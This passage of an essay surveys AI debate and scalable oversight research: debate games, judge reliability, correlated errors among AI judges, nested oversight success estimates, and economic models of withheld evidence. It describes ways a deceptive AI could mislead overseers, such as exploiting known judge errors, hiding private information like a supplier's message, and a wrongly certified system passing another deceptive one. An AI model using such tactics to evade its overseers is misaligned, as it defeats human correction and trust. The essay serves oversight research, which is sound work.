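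For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, of which there are about 10³⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge still tests only one number.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's because he has to know which half is false. If he knew only that the total was wrong and picked halves at random, he might pick a true one, and Alice could then defend it honestly. With one false half in each round, he would reach the error once in 16 attempts in the small example and once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts in the large one.

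The two possible results also give the judge different kinds of evidence. When Alice loses, the judge has personally checked one of her statements and found it false. But when she wins, the judge may have learned only that 13 is prime, which is almost no evidence about the total. Her win counts as evidence only if Bob would have found a false half had there been one.

### Bad arguments have rebuttals

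In the 2018 analysis, the judge is slow but never wrong, and debate lets it settle harder questions. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, starts from a judge who makes mistakes. He imagines someone who chooses a delivery route with an AI adviser's help and approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. In his *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, further rounds are meant to correct such errors.

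Demski builds on Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that there is always a way to explain to a person why a bad option is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He thinks the hypothesis is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but asks what it would mean for an outcome to violate our values if nobody could explain to us how.

Training an AI system to produce defeaters isn't enough, because the system may learn to argue convincingly against anything. Demski therefore adds a second assumption, that "defeaters have defeaters". If a rebuttal is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad, and the same holds for bad replies at every later level. The opponent standard needs a similar assumption to catch every bad argument. The standard only defines what exposing an argument would involve, so a bad argument with no rebuttal would pass.

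His scoring differs from the 2018 game. The judge rates each contribution as it arrives, supposing for the moment that nobody will defeat it. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive rebuttal, and the debater it defeats loses two. In his example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill:

- One AI suggests buying a kitten.
- The other objects that the person might soon move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking donuts to work. The judge finds this decisive.
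- The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that everyone at the office is too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge now sides with the first AI.
- The second concedes.

Demski chose a two-point penalty so that a beaten debater would rather concede than bluff. If a dishonest rebuttal convinces the judge and the opponent then refutes it with probability r, the bluffer's expected score is 1 − 2r, which is negative when r is above one half. With a one-point penalty, the expected score would be 1 − r, which is positive unless refutation is certain.

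### When every argument has a convincing rebuttal

Even if every bad argument has a rebuttal, good arguments may have them too. A false rebuttal can also convince the judge, at least until somebody answers it. Demski calls this a pseudo-defeater and accepts that if every argument has one, the game can settle into any of several equilibria, some of them dishonest. Even an honest debater may prefer to resign early against an opponent who might be lying, to avoid repeated two-point losses.

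Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the worst case in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, where every statement, true or false, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge. The game then doesn't distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no way of scoring the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. Either the first debater says something and the second concedes, or they rebut each other until time runs out and whoever spoke last wins. Demski agreed, and added a note to his post acknowledging that the post gives little reason to prefer scoring in which one side's loss is larger than the other's gain.

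The worst case also makes the opponent standard trivial. If replies can go on forever, no rebuttal survives every reply, so no argument is exposable. If the number of moves is fixed, any argument is exposable when the opponent moves last. The standard therefore needs a second premise, that some good arguments have no convincing rebuttal that the opponent can find. In Shah's version, arguments come to an end within the length of the debate, so the honest debater can reach a point that the liar can't convincingly answer.

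Demski preferred the weaker premise that, although a clever enough adversary could rebut anything, honest rebuttals are much easier to find than false ones. This may be enough for debaters of a given ability, but it is less reassuring about stronger ones. If both debaters become more capable, they remain evenly matched but can find false rebuttals that neither could find before, so a judge who was good enough earlier may no longer be.

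Barnes and colleagues had already seen honest debaters fail to persuade judges with good rebuttals. In their early debates on physics questions, the players wrote freely, so the dishonest player could pretend not to understand a question, ask a new one, or keep repeating the most appealing part of the case. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not judge reliably. The researchers then made the players choose one disputed claim at a time and decided the whole debate on the final, narrow claim. This stopped some of the evasion, but dishonest players still exploited vague wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

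### Christiano and Dai on manipulation

Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI and philosophy, discussed a similar question about people whose AI assistants protect them from manipulation. Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it. He asked how Christiano's own AI could distinguish this from ordinary conversation.

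Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. His clearest case is an attacker that generates many messages and sends the one it expects to manipulate the target most effectively. An equally sophisticated defender would make the same prediction, and could warn the target or filter out the message.

He gave a more exact version. Let X be the judgment that Christiano would reach after ideal deliberation and X′ the judgment he actually reaches. X″ is his AI's best guess at X after seeing X′. The attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well. Let I stand for everything the attacker knows, and suppose the defending AI knows it too. The attacker chose M using only I, so M brings the defender no news about X. The rest follows from a basic rule of probability, that nobody can expect their own estimate to move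 in a particular direction:

E[X″ | I] = E[X | I]

The left side is the estimate the attacker expects the defender to have after the message, and the right side is the defender's estimate before it. If the attacker could predict a rise, the defender could too, and would already have allowed for it. For example, suppose both expect M to raise Christiano's confidence in the ideology from 40% to 70% whether or not the ideology is sound. The defender will then treat 70% confidence after M as it would have treated 40% without M.

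This is a strong argument for the opponent standard, because the defender only has to match the attacker. However, matching the attacker protects the AI's own estimate. A debater would also have to make the person see the problem, and the argument doesn't establish whether the AI can do that.

Dai's objection concerned philosophy. He had in mind an attack that looks like a normal discussion of what people ought to do, but with each contribution chosen to lead towards one conclusion. It may include a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI can recognise as such. Dai thought they could reliably detect such errors only if they knew what kinds of reasoning lead to truth in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out.

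Christiano replied that the defender would notice, after several messages, that the errors kept favouring the same conclusion. But he conceded that the defender could be fooled if the attacker drafts several things a person might naturally say and sends the one that most favours its conclusion. The defender can tell which of two messages favours the conclusion more, but it never sees the rejected drafts, so it can't tell whether the message is surprisingly favourable or whether honest reasoning simply leads that way. Christiano thought the defender could be fooled this way only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender does not.

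His concession covers the case where the attacker knows more. Dai's objection applies even when both sides know the same things, because recognising that a message favours a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. No one has shown that a debate about ethics ends at a step a layperson can check, the way a debate about primes ends at a number the judge can test.

### What is still assumed

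The standard does without a wise judge, but it still depends on several conditions:

- **The judge gets the last small step right.** It must also follow the narrowing well enough to see why that step matters.
- **The judge may suppose that one debater is honest,** or at least that a false claim would have drawn a challenge.
- **The debaters are equals.** They have the same abilities and each knows what the other knows.
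- **The opponent can find the flaw,** as well as knowing that there is one.
- **Training finds the winning replies.** The best strategy is no help if neither debater learns it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the judge's task with a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree on three statements about "functors" and dispute whether a fourth follows from them. The judge can check the inference without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, since people may be poor at checking statements full of words they don't understand, and a debater might slip in a step with a hidden flaw. People also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. It is also unclear whether every sound judgment comes down to one small step. The method works when the parts of a case add up, as the prime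 counts do, but a judgment that weighs many kinds of evidence may not divide into separate parts as easily.

Barnes and colleagues made the assumption about honesty explicit by telling judges that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and truthful. This was true because they had assigned the roles, but nobody can promise it outside an experiment. Demski raised the problem using the example of a judge who can add only two numbers and must rule on the sum of a long list. If the judge trusts neither debater, the debate supplies only unverified subtotals and a few sums short enough to check, which is not enough to decide. If the judge trusts the first debater, the second can hardly change the verdict.

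Christiano suggested that when a claim goes unchallenged and there is time for a debate of length N + 1, such a judge should assume that the claim's author could have defended it in a debate of length N. The judge then relies on the opponent's wish to win instead of the debater's honesty. He acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training, and that it is an open research question how much a judge can infer from it later.

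Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is too strong, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. To keep the two equal, they would train both with the same weights and could let each read the other's internal activations.

The requirement to find the flaw is harder to meet. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 result needs Bob to determine which of Alice's subclaims is false, which may take far more computing than making them did. They propose a game in which he only has to understand the structure of her argument. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying that two-thirds of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and both sides accept that a majority would settle the matter. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks a paper at random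 from her two-thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false subclaim.

If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the game's rules, he can win by showing that her case is this fragile. Honest play is then the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, although Bob may need many repetitions to catch a lie several levels down. The guarantee covers only claims Alice can support without fragile steps, and it assumes that human judgment is the source of the right answers.

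### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's effort by the number of bits it must read from the question and the debate. They prove that a judge can settle essentially every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

The proof uses the same division of labour as the prime example. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the judge's own checking procedure. Bob points to one operation whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer, the two inputs and the output. If the procedure has s operations, the pointer takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total.

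The authors give the example of a question one million bits long and say the judge needs to read only around 20 bits. Their formula gives roughly that for a procedure with a million operations (23 bits), but 43 bits for one with a trillion. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, and the judge can't do much better. A judge who reads k bits can reach at most 2ᵏ places in the question, so any question whose answer depends on all of its million bits requires about 20.

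This is good news about how much work judging takes, but it doesn't make the other conditions easier to meet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a step, and they list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Human judges also read sentences rather than bits, and the meaning of a sentence can be disputed.

### Whether debaters learn to win

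The theory so far describes perfect play before a judge whose standards the debaters know. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn those standards from successive verdicts. Their debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face. A mistake is a round in which the first debater proposes the wrong answer. Nobody tells the debaters the right answer.

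A winning strategy can exist without the debaters learning it. Suppose each debater tries only to limit how many rounds it could lose in the worst case. For the critic, the worst case is an arguer who is right every time, against whom it loses every round whatever it does. By this measure, all of the critic's strategies are equally good, including one that never exposes a false answer. In one of the paper's examples, such debaters are wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long training lasts. Penalising the critic only for losing rounds it could have won reduces the expected number of mistakes to 1.5 in total.

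Even with that correction, debaters can learn poorly by competing. Lechner and colleagues construct another case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters, who choose their arguments together to find out what the judge's verdicts depend on, make at most one mistake. A critic's failure to rebut an argument is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the critic may never have learned how to rebut it.

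Lechner and colleagues also let the judge give k wrong verdicts. For some sets of judges that debaters could otherwise learn with at most d mistakes, every learner then makes mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels the learner sees are correct, the number of mistakes can stay close to k over a long run. The k × d result is a worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that typical training would fail. It also makes the judge's last small step more important, because one wrong verdict during training can cause mistakes in many later debates.

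## Whether the stronger judge's reliability can be checked

A stronger trusted judge has to get the whole verdict right, usually on a question whose answer nobody can look up, while a debate judge has to get only one small step right. Anyone who doubts the stronger judge's verdict could ask an even more capable judge to review it, but they would have the same doubt about the reviewer, and adding more reviewers would always leave the last one unchecked.

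Christiano concedes in *Towards formalizing universality* that such evaluations have to "bottom out somewhere", and in his definition they end with an observer who already trusts the judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call the practical problem a "dependency trap". People want AI systems to help where human expertise runs out, but they need human judgment to be confident the systems are reliable there.

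People could check the judge without relying on a still stronger one by testing it on questions with known answers, looking for agreement among several judges, or building it from parts weak enough to check.

### Questions with known answers

The standard experiment of this kind is sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability at a task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who know less about the task than the model does, try to get reliable work out of it without the experts' help. Once they are satisfied, the experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the method and try again. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The goal is a method dependable enough that researchers no longer need the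 experts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others concerned a 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to consult. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. Each task had only five people and 100 questions, and the team excluded one person per task who had done far better than the others without help.

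Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Their less encouraging explanation is that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, but it requires no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

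In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know about and used a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

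More recent work extends the range of tasks that experts can grade. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software requirements, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates the result. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that no single expert can judge. It uses "complementary labels", which rule out an answer without giving the right one. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't heart disease. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance from such labels. This lets experts test a judge on anything within their combined knowledge, but not beyond it.

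### What 300 correct verdicts prove

Suppose the company tests the stronger judge on 300 past billing changes whose effects are now known, and the judge makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing one is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Bringing the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

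This bound applies only to future cases that arise in the same way as the 300. A judge that wrongly approves one change in 200 still has a 22% chance of passing the audit. A system that could predict the judge's mistakes might draft 1,000 changes and submit one that the judge will wrongly approve. If the drafts resemble ordinary changes, there is a 99.3% chance that they include at least one such change. A judge that is right 99.5% of the time on ordinary changes could then be wrong on nearly every change it receives.

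Training can select for the judge's mistakes in the same way, even if the system doesn't plan to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training in which a model earns a reward whenever a verifier accepts its answer. The model can learn to produce wrongly accepted answers more often, so auditing the verifier before training doesn't limit its error rate afterwards. The company could instead audit the changes that the trained system submits, but it would need to know which of those are safe.

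Bowman discusses the same gap in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wants to train human judges extensively on questions whose answers people can check, then have them judge much harder and less familiar ones. He calls it "a big open question" whether their skill will transfer. He also worries about blind spots, which are topics or types of argument where people keep making mistakes no matter how often someone corrects them.

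### Agreement among judges

We can measure how often judges agree without knowing the correct answers. If five judges were each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on only one in 100,000 questions. But AI judges' errors are far from independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than this figure suggests.

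*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model that graded weaker models overrated them because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

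A standard formula converts shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) both used this formula to measure panels of AI judges.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
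|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's judges decided how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

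Hossain and colleagues found the same problem in stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining strong and weak models adds independent evidence because the two groups make different mistakes, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

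Using another kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with what it calls decision models, a different type of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give different answers to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made ten or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to work out, without an answer key, every set of scores that is logically consistent with the judges' answers. Some of those sets include shared errors, so the method can't rule out that judges who always agree are wrong together.

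### Persuasive wrong answers

An arguer can also cause a judge's errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation, but only 29–30% when the same answers came with a plausible one. Arguments that used persuasion techniques worked no better than plain justifications. Judges that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" still accepted it 36–39% of the time after seeing an explanation.

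The judges also accepted more correct answers when they saw explanations, so the main effect was to make them more lenient. On average, they could answer only about half of the questions correctly themselves. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient on another set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted about a third of the wrong answers.

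In mathematics, persuasion had a smaller effect on an earlier generation of models. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added sentences to incorrect solutions, such as a claim that an expert had validated the work. This raised the judges' scores by up to 8%, and larger models were not much more resistant.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) has a more reassuring result. AI judges in simulated court cases were given a lawyer's argument containing a planted error, along with the correct record. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, and three of the eight models accounted for most of those. But some judges may have remembered the case instead of checking the record. The judges pointed out and corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their instructions said this was their duty. The result also applies to judges who have a document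 that settles the matter, which the stronger trusted judge often lacks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines cases in which judges accepted wrong answers to puzzles about coloured grids. In 89–100% of these cases, the judge adopted the arguer's proposed rule and reran the arguer's examples without testing the rule on the grid in question. The critic made a similar mistake in 85–100% of the reviews in which it endorsed a wrong answer. Shared errors are therefore a problem for the opponent standard too, because an opponent that accepts the arguer's framing of a question may never check the part that contains the flaw.

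### Building the judge from weaker parts

People could also start with an AI judge they can test directly, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight and estimate how often it would succeed.

They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

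1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game wins about one time in 11. A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so the team fitted lines relating models' ratings in each role to their general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. Splitting a large gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds another chance of failure, so Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. The table gives their estimates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

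| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Success falls further as the gap grows. In three of the four games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the attacker, but not enough to make the chain reliable. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more.

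These figures are not forecasts for real oversight. The team tested only single steps, with models from early 2025 or before, and extrapolated to the full chain from straight-line fits. The models were following instructions to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a deceptive system wrongly certified at one step becomes the overseer for the next and could deliberately pass another deceptive system.

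### A debate as the trusted judge

*Towards formalizing universality* offers another way to build a stronger judge. Christiano's idealized judge is a debate between perfect debaters, with a human deciding who wins. For an arguer C, this judge is written A[C], and someone who doubts it can ask for a judge of the judge, A[A[C]]. Christiano hopes that this would be only a slightly longer debate. If so, each extra level of checking would take little extra work, though the observer would still have to trust the human who decides the debates. In the practical version, the debaters can also point to individual examples in C's training data.

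This construction builds the trusted-judge standard out of the opponent standard. If it works, the trusted judge can reject an argument because one debater can show the human what is wrong with it. But the judge then depends on every condition that debate does, and it can't be relied on to catch a flaw that neither debater can show the human.

### A flaw that the judge cannot explain

Suppose a stronger judge correctly rejects the billing change because, after studying millions of earlier changes, it has learned that code of this kind tends to lose records. But its assessment combines thousands of weak patterns, and no explanation it can give convinces the programmer. An opponent with the same abilities as the billing system also detects the problem but can't explain it convincingly either. Only the trusted-judge standard counts the system's argument as exposable.

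A flaw that no one can explain still counts because the programmer now believes something false that a better-informed evaluator would have rejected. The company will lose the same records whether or not anyone can explain the flaw. If unexplained flaws didn't count, training that penalised only exposable arguments would push a system towards those flaws.

The reason against counting an unexplained rejection is that the programmer has to make the decision and can't tell whether the rejection is correct. A standard that accepts such rejections lets whoever is the trusted judge condemn any argument without showing anything wrong with it. AI judges often share errors and yield to plausible explanations, so it is reasonable to ask for more than a verdict.

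Bowman concedes that if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, "we're stuck". He would have the judge stay at 50% unless a debater gives a fully satisfactory reason, which leaves some questions undecided but means fewer confident mistakes. An argument's length alone need not be an obstacle, as the debate about counting primes showed, but the flaw in the billing change doesn't reduce to any single step that the programmer can check.

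The opponent could still offer its track record. If it had warned about 300 past changes without explaining why, and 290 of them had lost records, the programmer could verify that and might reject this change too. But the billing system could reply that this change is unlike the other 300, and the programmer could not tell whether that was true.

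## When the deceiver knows something the opponent cannot

The opponent standard assumes that the opponent has all of the arguer's information. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues noted that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. They were discussing questions about material too large to show a person, such as a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky. The debaters would reveal small parts of it to the judge, which works only if those parts can't be faked.

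### The unseen coin

Suppose only the arguer has seen how a fair coin landed, and it wins if the judge accepts "heads". It will say "heads" either way. By Bayes' rule, the judge's estimate after hearing this is:

P(heads | arguer says "heads") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The arguer says "heads" with probability 1 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the judge learns nothing from the claim. The opponent can only object that the arguer might be lying, which the judge already knew. If the coin landed tails, the claim is false, but the opponent can't expose it.

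The opponent has to see how the coin landed and also have some way to show it to the judge. The opponent wins if the judge rejects "heads", so it will say "tails" whatever it saw, and the judge will hear the same two claims however the coin landed.

The opponent may have weaker evidence than the coin itself. Suppose it has a blurred photograph that it can't fake and that matches the true result 80% of the time. If the photograph looks like tails, the judge should be 80% confident in tails, and skilful argument about the photograph can't justify more confidence. A second photograph that also looks like tails, and whose errors are independent of the first, would raise the judge's confidence to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

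The opponent will show a photograph only if it looks like tails. If the judge knows that the opponent has one and the opponent doesn't show it, the judge can infer that it looks like heads and be 80% confident in heads. But suppose the opponent gets a photograph only half the time, and the judge can't tell when. The opponent then shows nothing 90% of the time when the coin landed heads and 60% of the time when it landed tails. The judge's confidence in heads should therefore be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, because the opponent may have had no photograph to show.

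### Penalties for lies that come out later

Sometimes the coin turns up afterwards. If someone catches a lie with probability q, lying pays only when:

(1 − q) × gain > q × penalty

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, lying raises the arguer's average score only if q is below 0.1. Randomly revealing the coin in slightly more than one round in ten would therefore deter an arguer that cares only about its average score. In general, the threshold is gain / (gain + penalty). If one lie gained 100 points and the penalty stayed at 9, the threshold would rise to about 92%, so occasional checks offer little protection against a single lie with a very large gain.

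The calculation also assumes that the check is always correct. Suppose the judge uses the 80% photograph as the check, and the arguer can either claim "heads" or say nothing and score zero. The arguer gains 1 if the photograph matches its claim and loses L if it doesn't. An arguer that tells the truth expects 0.8 − 0.2L, and a liar expects 0.2 − 0.8L. A penalty above 0.25 makes lying unprofitable, but a penalty above 4 makes honest claims unprofitable too. With the penalty of 9, which worked well with a perfect check, both honest and lying arguers would do better to say nothing.

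Deterring a lie also differs from exposing it. Suppose only the billing system receives a supplier's message that the archive holding the backup copies will close tonight. It hides the message and argues that deleting the old records is safe. The loss of the records may later show that the claim was false, and a penalty may discourage the next lie, but the opponent could not have exposed this one when the programmer had to decide.

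### Evidence that a party can withhold but not fake

Economists have long studied decisions that depend on information from people with a stake in the result. Part of this work concerns verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but not fake. Whether a party can produce such evidence depends on the facts. Anyone can claim to have paid a bill, but only someone who paid it can show a genuine receipt.

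Verifiable evidence can make silence informative. Suppose ten sellers have cars of quality 1 to 10, and each has a certificate that proves the quality. If buyers pay every silent seller the average price, the seller with the best car will show the certificate. This lowers the average among the silent sellers, so the seller with the next best car also wants to show one, and so on until only the seller with the worst car has no reason to. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that buyers know every seller has a certificate and that showing it costs little or nothing. In laboratory experiments, unravelling is often incomplete, partly because buyers overestimate the quality of what silent sellers are offering.

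Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons well about the parties' strategies and knows what evidence could exist and what each party wants. Competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

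In the coin example, if the arguer can show the coin and the judge knows this, the judge doesn't need an opponent. It can announce that it will assume tails unless the arguer shows heads. An opponent would help a less sophisticated judge who hadn't thought of this.

Debate meets the condition about opposed interests because only one side can win. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement of Milgrom and Roberts's result, all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. But that party must also have the evidence for it. When the coin lands tails, the opponent wants everyone to know, but this doesn't help if only the arguer can show the coin.

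Hearing from more parties doesn't always give a decision-maker more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, consider senders who must spend resources to disclose verifiable evidence. Under some conditions, when one sender discloses more, another discloses less, and the decision-maker can be worse off with an extra sender. The effect reverses when the senders must instead spend resources to conceal or falsify information. Each sender then has more reason to reveal what it knows if the others do.

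Evidence can also fall between a receipt and a bare assertion. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who can misrepresent evidence in their favour, but only at a cost. A computer log that someone could edit with enough effort is one example. How far a judge can rely on it depends on how much effort the arguer would need to fake it and how much the arguer stands to gain.

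### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

Legal systems handle missing evidence partly through the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which two parties make their cases to an impartial arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, and still found the adversarial procedure strictly better. Its advantage comes from placing the burden of proof effectively, which lets the arbitrator learn from contests that seem inconclusive.

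In a simplified example, party A and party B are equally likely to be in the right. Each has some chance of finding conclusive evidence about who is right, and shows it only if it is favourable. An arbitrator working alone has the average of the two parties' chances of finding the evidence, and guesses if the search fails. If an arbitrator instead hears the parties and neither shows anything, it rules against the party that was more likely to have found evidence.

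| A's chance of finding evidence | B's chance | Wrong rulings, arbitrator alone | Wrong rulings after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the second row, A is right but unable to prove it in 10% of all disputes, and B is right but unable to prove it in 40%. When neither shows evidence, B is right four times out of five, and ruling for B leads to a wrong decision in only 10% of all disputes. This example has a tie when the parties are equally well informed, so it illustrates how the burden of proof works but doesn't reproduce Shin's full result.

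The 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* also reports increasing marginal returns to a party's information, but not to the arbitrator's. The simplified example shows the same pattern. If B's chance is 50%, raising A's from 20% to 50% changes nothing, but raising it from 50% to 80% reduces wrong rulings from 25% to 10%. For an arbitrator working alone, every ten-point improvement reduces wrong rulings by the same five points. If this holds for AI systems, giving more information to an already well-informed debater could help more than giving it to the judge.

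In the last row of the table, only the arguer can show the coin. An uninformed opponent can expose a lie by pointing out that the arguer could have shown the coin and chose not to. But this works only if the arguer could prove a true claim. If nobody can show the coin, requiring proof from the arguer means rejecting "heads" every time, including the half of cases in which it is true.

The arbitrator must also know who was better placed to find the evidence. In the second row, putting the burden on B by mistake would make 40% of rulings wrong, which is worse than the arbitrator would do alone. A deceiver therefore benefits if the judge doesn't know that the deceiver has private information. In the billing example, a programmer who doesn't know that the system receives messages from suppliers has no reason to demand the supplier's message.

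An opponent might also accuse an honest arguer of hiding something. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. They then let one party cross-examine its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld relevant information. They find that, without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

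### How people decide when the facts don't come out

The theory assumes that a judge draws the right conclusion from silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, tested this with decision-makers under adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, in cases where the proceedings did not reveal the decisive facts. The decision-makers did not reason as Shin's model describes. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined to divide the amount at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial procedure.

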